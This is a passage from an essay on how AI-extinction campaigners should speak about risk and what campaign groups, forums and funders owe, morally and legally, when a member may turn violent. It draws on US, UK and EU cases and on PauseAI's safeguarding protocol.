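Someone who thinks extinction is likely would mislead people by calling it a remote possibility. Campaigners already accuse the industry of hiding its fears. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote in a post that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private (quoted in Solnit 2026, *Yes They Want to Kill Us*). If campaigners also played down their fears and their followers found out, the most frightened followers would have good reason to think that everyone was concealing how bad things were.

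But campaigners can drop a good deal of alarming language and be more accurate as a result. A speaker who puts the risk at 60% shouldn't say AI will kill us all. Someone who thinks 2027 is the earliest plausible date, and a later one much more likely, misleads people by mentioning only 2027. A precise deadline is also risky because, as it approaches, a desperate person may decide there is no time left for peaceful methods, and 2027 is now less than a month away.

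Accusations of murder are even harder to justify. Stop AI described OpenAI's work as the "attempted murder of everyone", and Reichstadter said of the company, "These people want to see you dead." An executive can be reckless without wanting anyone to die. Calling that person a murderer misstates their intentions and invites listeners to think of an attack as self-defence. Lubrano cites research suggesting that when people can't hold anyone responsible for harm done by an algorithm, they turn their anger on visible individuals. Nobody has tested whether dropping these accusations would prevent violence, but campaigners could drop them without leaving out anything true.

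Abrams wants the public discussion to rest on facts rather than fear. This is difficult for a speaker who sincerely believes there is a 90% chance of extinction within five years, because if the speaker is right, the facts are frightening. The speaker can still explain where the number comes from, mention that many experts put it much lower, and describe what governments could do. These steps won't make the estimate comforting, so somebody should stay after a public talk to speak to anyone who looks shaken.

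## What do organisations and forums owe when a member becomes dangerous?

Campaign groups and forums may have a moral duty to act when someone turns dangerous, even where the law would let them do nothing. Much of what people expect of them is decent but not legally required, like a speaker staying behind to talk to a shaken listener.

### Four grounds of responsibility

A group may have to deal with a dangerous person because it:

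- helped to make them dangerous
- gave them a role, money or information
- knows about the danger
- can do something about it at a reasonable cost.

Those who caused the danger have the heaviest duty. An organiser who has urged a volunteer to "teach an executive a lesson" must try to stop him, even if that means confessing to the police. The dispute over rhetoric is about whether a sincere warning about extinction also counts as a cause. A group that gave someone a role has a narrower duty to take back whatever that person could misuse. If it gave its treasurer the bank password, it must be able to cancel it, and if outsiders trusted him because the group vouched for him, it should tell them when it no longer does.

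Someone who learns of a plan to kill and can ring the police in five minutes ought to do so, even if they have never met the killer or the victim. But knowledge alone doesn't oblige a volunteer to confront an armed man, because the danger is too great. Those who are able to act but don't know of a threat are obliged to do very little. A large group could hire investigators to look into all its followers, but it has no duty to do so.

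Marta, Tom and Priya, the invented chapter leader, volunteer and forum user, show how the grounds vary.

| Ground | Marta, who leads a chapter | Tom, a vetted volunteer | Priya, an anonymous forum user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | The group trained her and taught her its tactics | It may have influenced him | It has probably had little effect on her |
| Role or resources | A title, passwords, reporters' trust | Leaflets, perhaps a contact list | An account |
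| Knowledge | Colleagues talk to her every week | One or two organisers know him | Moderators have seen a few dozen comments |
| Ability | Remove her, freeze the accounts, talk to her friends | Talk to him or suspend him | Message her, ban her, give police her username |

All four grounds are weaker for Priya than for Marta, so the group owes less in Priya's case. The group also has far more people like Priya than like Marta. If organisers spent half an hour a month getting to know each person, they would need two hours a month for four leaders and 2,500 hours a month for 5,000 forum users.

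Forums still have the same duty as organisations to report a definite plan. If Priya writes that she will kill a named executive on Friday, the moderators should call the police as quickly as Marta's colleagues would if Marta said it. But the moderators have less of a duty to notice her earlier or to stay in touch with her afterwards.

### When words break the law

American courts give weight to the first two grounds and mostly ignore the others. They are also reluctant to treat words as the cause of somebody else's violence. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had told a filmed rally that there might have to be "some revengeance taken". Under that ruling, advocating lawbreaking is protected unless the speaker intends, and is likely to cause, imminent lawless action. Habryka uses this test as a rough guide on LessWrong.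 Someone who writes that it would be right to kill AI executives one day is therefore protected, but someone who urges an angry crowd to storm an executive's house probably isn't.

Threats have a lower standard. Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, some of them telling her to die. She kept blocking him, stopped walking alone and cancelled performances. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that the sender consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as a threat of violence, but not that he meant to frighten anyone. Jokes and obvious exaggeration don't count as threats, so Tom's remark about an executive's plane would be lawful. A moderator's warning could matter in a prosecution, because a user who has been told that his messages sound threatening can't easily claim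 he didn't realise it.

Both rulings limit what governments may punish. They don't stop PauseAI or LessWrong from deleting a post that the state would have to tolerate, so "it's legal" is a weak objection to a ban.

### When a group answers for its members

In 1966 black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began a boycott of white merchants. The boycott was mostly peaceful but involved some acts of violence, and Charles Evers, a local organiser for the NAACP, a civil rights group, spoke of breaking the necks of people who ignored it. A state judge held 130 defendants, including the national NAACP, liable for $1.25 million.

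In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the damages award and held that people don't become liable just by belonging to a group in which others are violent. A leader like Evers could be liable if he had "authorized, directed, or ratified" the wrongdoing, or if his speeches had incited it. An organisation is liable for what its agents do within the authority it has given them, or appears to have given them, and for acts that it knew about and specifically approved.

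By this standard, a protest group wouldn't be liable if Tom punched a guard on his own initiative. The group might be liable if Marta told volunteers to push through a line of guards, because the volunteers could reasonably think she spoke for the group. A group can reduce that risk by telling volunteers that no leader has authority to order force.

A lawsuit from Louisiana, known in earlier rounds as *Mckesson v. Doe*, could weaken this protection. In July 2016 the Black Lives Matter activist DeRay Mckesson joined a protest in Baton Rouge over a police killing. Someone who has not been identified threw a rock or piece of concrete that hit a police officer, John Ford, in the face. Ford lost teeth, suffered a concussion and later left the force. He sued Mckesson for negligence, arguing that Mckesson had led the crowd onto a road when he should have foreseen a violent clash with the police.

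A trial judge ruled for Mckesson in 2024. On 19 March 2026 an appeals panel reversed that decision by two votes to one and sent the claim to a jury. Jones (2026) wrote for the majority in *Ford v. McKesson* that Louisiana law recognises a duty not to negligently bring about another person's crime, and that Ford had seen Mckesson giving orders to block traffic. Judge Carolyn King dissented, pointing out that local people had organised the protest and invited Mckesson, and that Ford admitted he couldn't hear what Mckesson had said to the crowd.

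On 30 July, the full Fifth Circuit refused by ten votes to six to rehear *Ford v. Mckesson* (2026). Judge James Ho repeated his view that the Constitution "protects protest, not trespass". Judge Don Willett, writing for the dissenters, said the ruling created a new wrong of "negligent protest", which made organisers liable for a stranger's foreseeable violence even if they didn't intend it. On 20 November, Mckesson's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to take the case, according to the ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group that represents him. No jury has yet heard Ford's claim.

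Willett has the better argument about causation. Since nobody knows who threw the rock, nobody knows whether that person had followed Mckesson or even heard of him. But Ho's distinction matters to AI campaigners. PauseAI US keeps its protests lawful and the pavement clear, whereas Stop AI has chained doors shut, which is much closer to the conduct that exposed Mckesson to a trial. The ruling doesn't bind courts in California, where Stop AI has held its blockades, but if the Supreme Court endorsed it, anyone planning a blockade would have to consider what a stranger in the crowd might do. Organisers might also try to avoid looking like leaders, which would be unfortunate, because a crowd is safer when somebody has the authority to calm it down.

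### Why therapists must warn and campaigners usually needn't

The best-known American duty to warn comes from the California Supreme Court case *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (Tobriner, 1976). A patient of a University of California psychologist had killed Tatiana Tarasoff, and her parents sued. The court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens, even if that means breaking confidentiality.

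Whether people have a duty to act depends on their relationships as well as on what they know. Casebriefs' *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* explains that the common law traditionally required people to control someone, or warn about them, only if they had a special relationship with that person or the possible victim. A therapist has taken on the patient's care and has some training in judging danger. Campus police had briefly detained the same patient and let him go, but they had no such relationship, so the court rejected the claim that they should have warned Tarasoff, according to PastPaperHero's *Tarasoff v. Regents of Univ. of Cal*.

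If police officers who had detained the man owed her no warning, a volunteer who has read someone's posts is unlikely to owe one either. A psychologist who joins PauseAI still has the duty towards people her patients threaten, but not towards people threatened by someone she meets at a march. This can change if a group promises to protect someone. If an executive cancels her bodyguard because campaigners promised to warn her of any threat, and they then fail to warn her of one, she has a much stronger claim against them.

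### Forums and what their users write

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects technology companies from liability for what users publish, as SCOTUSblog explains. It is the main reason LessWrong can host an argument about violence without having to defend every comment in court. The protection covers users' words and not a site's own, so it wouldn't apply to a moderator who wrote a threat. The Supreme Court could have decided how far the protection extends in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, but left the question open.

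It could do so because it had decided a related case on other grounds. In 2017 a gunman acting for Islamic State killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google for aiding and abetting the attack, saying the companies had known for years that the group recruited on their sites. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). It held that knowing terrorists used the platforms and failing to remove them did not amount to knowingly giving substantial help to this attack, and that the family had identified no duty to remove such users. In a passage quoted by Techdirt, the Court compared this to watching a robbery without calling the police, which doesn't count as helping the robber.

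The family had not alleged that the attacker used the platforms to plan the shooting or that the companies had encouraged him. A moderator who knowingly put an attacker in touch with accomplices would face a much greater legal risk. The law in the case covers only international terrorism, but the Court based its reasoning on older principles about helping wrongdoers, which other courts can apply more widely. An American court is therefore unlikely to hold a forum liable merely for leaving an ugly comment up, even if the forum should have acted.

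### Britain and the European Union

In Europe, knowing about a planned attack is more likely to create a legal duty to report it. The United Kingdom's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to withhold information from the police, without a reasonable excuse, if a person knows or believes it might help prevent an act of terrorism. The Act's definition of terrorism can include serious violence meant to influence a government for a political cause. If Tom told a volunteer in London that he planned to kill an executive to force a ban on AI, the volunteer could commit an offence by keeping quiet, while a volunteer in San Francisco generally wouldn't.

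The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the authorities promptly when they learn something that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life. For PauseAI's chat server, that duty probably falls more on Discord, which hosts it, than on its volunteer moderators.

In its safeguarding protocol, PauseAI acknowledges that reporting duties vary by country and asks organisers to learn the local ones. This is a lot to expect of someone who started a chapter last month. PauseAI could pay a lawyer to write a page on these duties for each country where it has a group.

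### What they owe beyond the law

Anyone who knows of a serious danger to a particular person should make sure that person is warned. American courts are unlikely to require a campaign group to do this, but a warning takes only a phone call and could save a life. The duty holds even if the group thinks the person at risk is doing something terrible. A group that warned only people it approved of would not be fully rejecting violence.

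A group needs a named contact so that warnings reach someone who can pass them on. It also needs records, because a person's odd remark may mean little until someone sees that it is part of a pattern. PauseAI's protocol handles both fairly well. The contact's username should be easy to find on the server, and records should include the person's own words, what the contact did and why. Chapter leaders must submit their notes to a restricted inbox and then delete their own copies, which protects a person who turns out to be harmless. The protocol also forbids punishing anyone who reports a concern in good faith but is mistaken.

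But the protocol's list of people the contact may share information with leaves out the possible victim and other campaign groups. It covers senior staff, the police, child protection services and companies that run online platforms. The contact could probably rely on the clause about risks to the wider community, but someone who has just read a death threat shouldn't have to interpret a policy before ringing the person threatened. PauseAI should add possible victims and other campaign groups to the list.

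Groups need to share information because one person may use several of their spaces, as the man accused of attacking Altman's home did. The contacts should pass on only what someone said or did that suggested violence, so that nobody gets blacklisted for being annoying. They need to agree on this in advance, because several of these groups have fallen out and may ignore a rival's warning or suspect it is meant to cause trouble.

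Funders are responsible mainly because they provide resources. A foundation that pays an organiser's salary has helped to give that person influence over frightened people. It can reasonably require a written policy, a contact, someone outside the leadership to hear complaints about leaders, and approval from two people for large payments. It should also pay for the time this takes, or it will get a document hastily copied from another group. It shouldn't ask for the names of people under suspicion, because it has no use for them. It also shouldn't cut off a group for reporting an incident, because the next group would then keep quiet. Funders can't set these conditions for a group that lives on small donations.

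Because forums give their users little more than an audience, they don't have to investigate everyone who writes something grim. They should give users a way to report threats, have a person read each report, keep a copy of any threat they delete, and call the police when a threat is specific.

### Is this too much to ask of volunteers?

A group as small as Stop AI is unlikely to have anybody trained to judge whether a person is dangerous, so its members may accuse someone harmless or wrongly decide that a dangerous person is safe. Accepting these duties also gives reporters and lawyers a standard to hold the group to. If it has promised to look into worrying behaviour, it will look worse after an attack than a group that knew just as little but promised nothing.

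The Mckesson case shows that this fear has some basis. After the protest, Mckesson helped bring a lawsuit on behalf of arrested demonstrators, and in his court filing he cited his "leadership" as a reason he could represent them. Jones treated this as evidence that Mckesson had led the protest, but King thought it showed no such thing. Organisers who read the two opinions may decide never to describe themselves as responsible for anything.

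But most of these duties require no special skill. A volunteer can write down what Tom said and send it to someone without predicting what he will do, and the contact can pass a threat to the police without predicting it either. A group that stays silent about its duties can still be blamed. In April, reporters began asking Elmore about the accused man, although he had never taken part in her group's work. A dated record lets a group show what it knew and did, so people can judge it on that instead of on the fact that an attack took place.

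The objection does show that a group should be careful what it promises. Five volunteers can keep a promise to pass threats on to the police, but not a promise to keep everyone safe. Small groups shouldn't claim to assess people or monitor their members. Several of them could share one trained contact, which would cost a funder less than a separate expert for each group.

### Must a movement disown a stranger's attack?

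In the Mississippi boycott case, the state judge held the national NAACP liable partly because it had never repudiated what Evers did. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this, saying that nobody has a legal duty to repudiate another person's acts unless they would be liable for those acts anyway. Failing to condemn violence can still count against someone in court. Jones mentioned more than once that Mckesson had refused to condemn violence in a television interview, and counted this among the reasons for letting a jury decide whether he had been careless. This seems to be poor evidence, since what someone is willing to say about violence in general reveals little about how he led a particular march.

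Morally, a group that has never heard of an attacker didn't cause the danger, gave him nothing and knew nothing. Only the fourth ground applies, because a statement takes little effort. It may also do some good. The document that Moreno-Gama was allegedly carrying contained an appeal for others to join him, and a reader tempted to do so might be put off if the campaigners he admires call the attack wrong. A frightened victim may also be relieved to hear it. These are good reasons to make a statement, but they don't give critics a right to demand one.

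People who demand that every campaigner condemn an attack are assuming that those who say nothing approve of it. Many Muslims have faced the same demand after attacks by jihadis they had never met, and resented that assumption. Anyone who demands a condemnation from people who fear extinction from AI should, to be consistent, also demand one from the AI executives who have voiced the same fear. Each new incident would also bring a new demand. Police didn't link the people who smashed windows at Mila to any group, and if PauseAI issued a statement after every such incident, it would start to look implicated.

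A group has a stronger obligation if the attacker used its spaces or claimed to act in its name. It then owes the public an accurate account of the attacker's involvement more than a show of outrage. PauseAI gave most of such an account in April, when it described what the accused man had done on its server. A spokesperson who is asked directly whether an attack was wrong should say yes, because refusing to answer would leave frightened people guessing about the group's position. A volunteer handing out leaflets doesn't owe passers-by an apology for someone the volunteer has never met.
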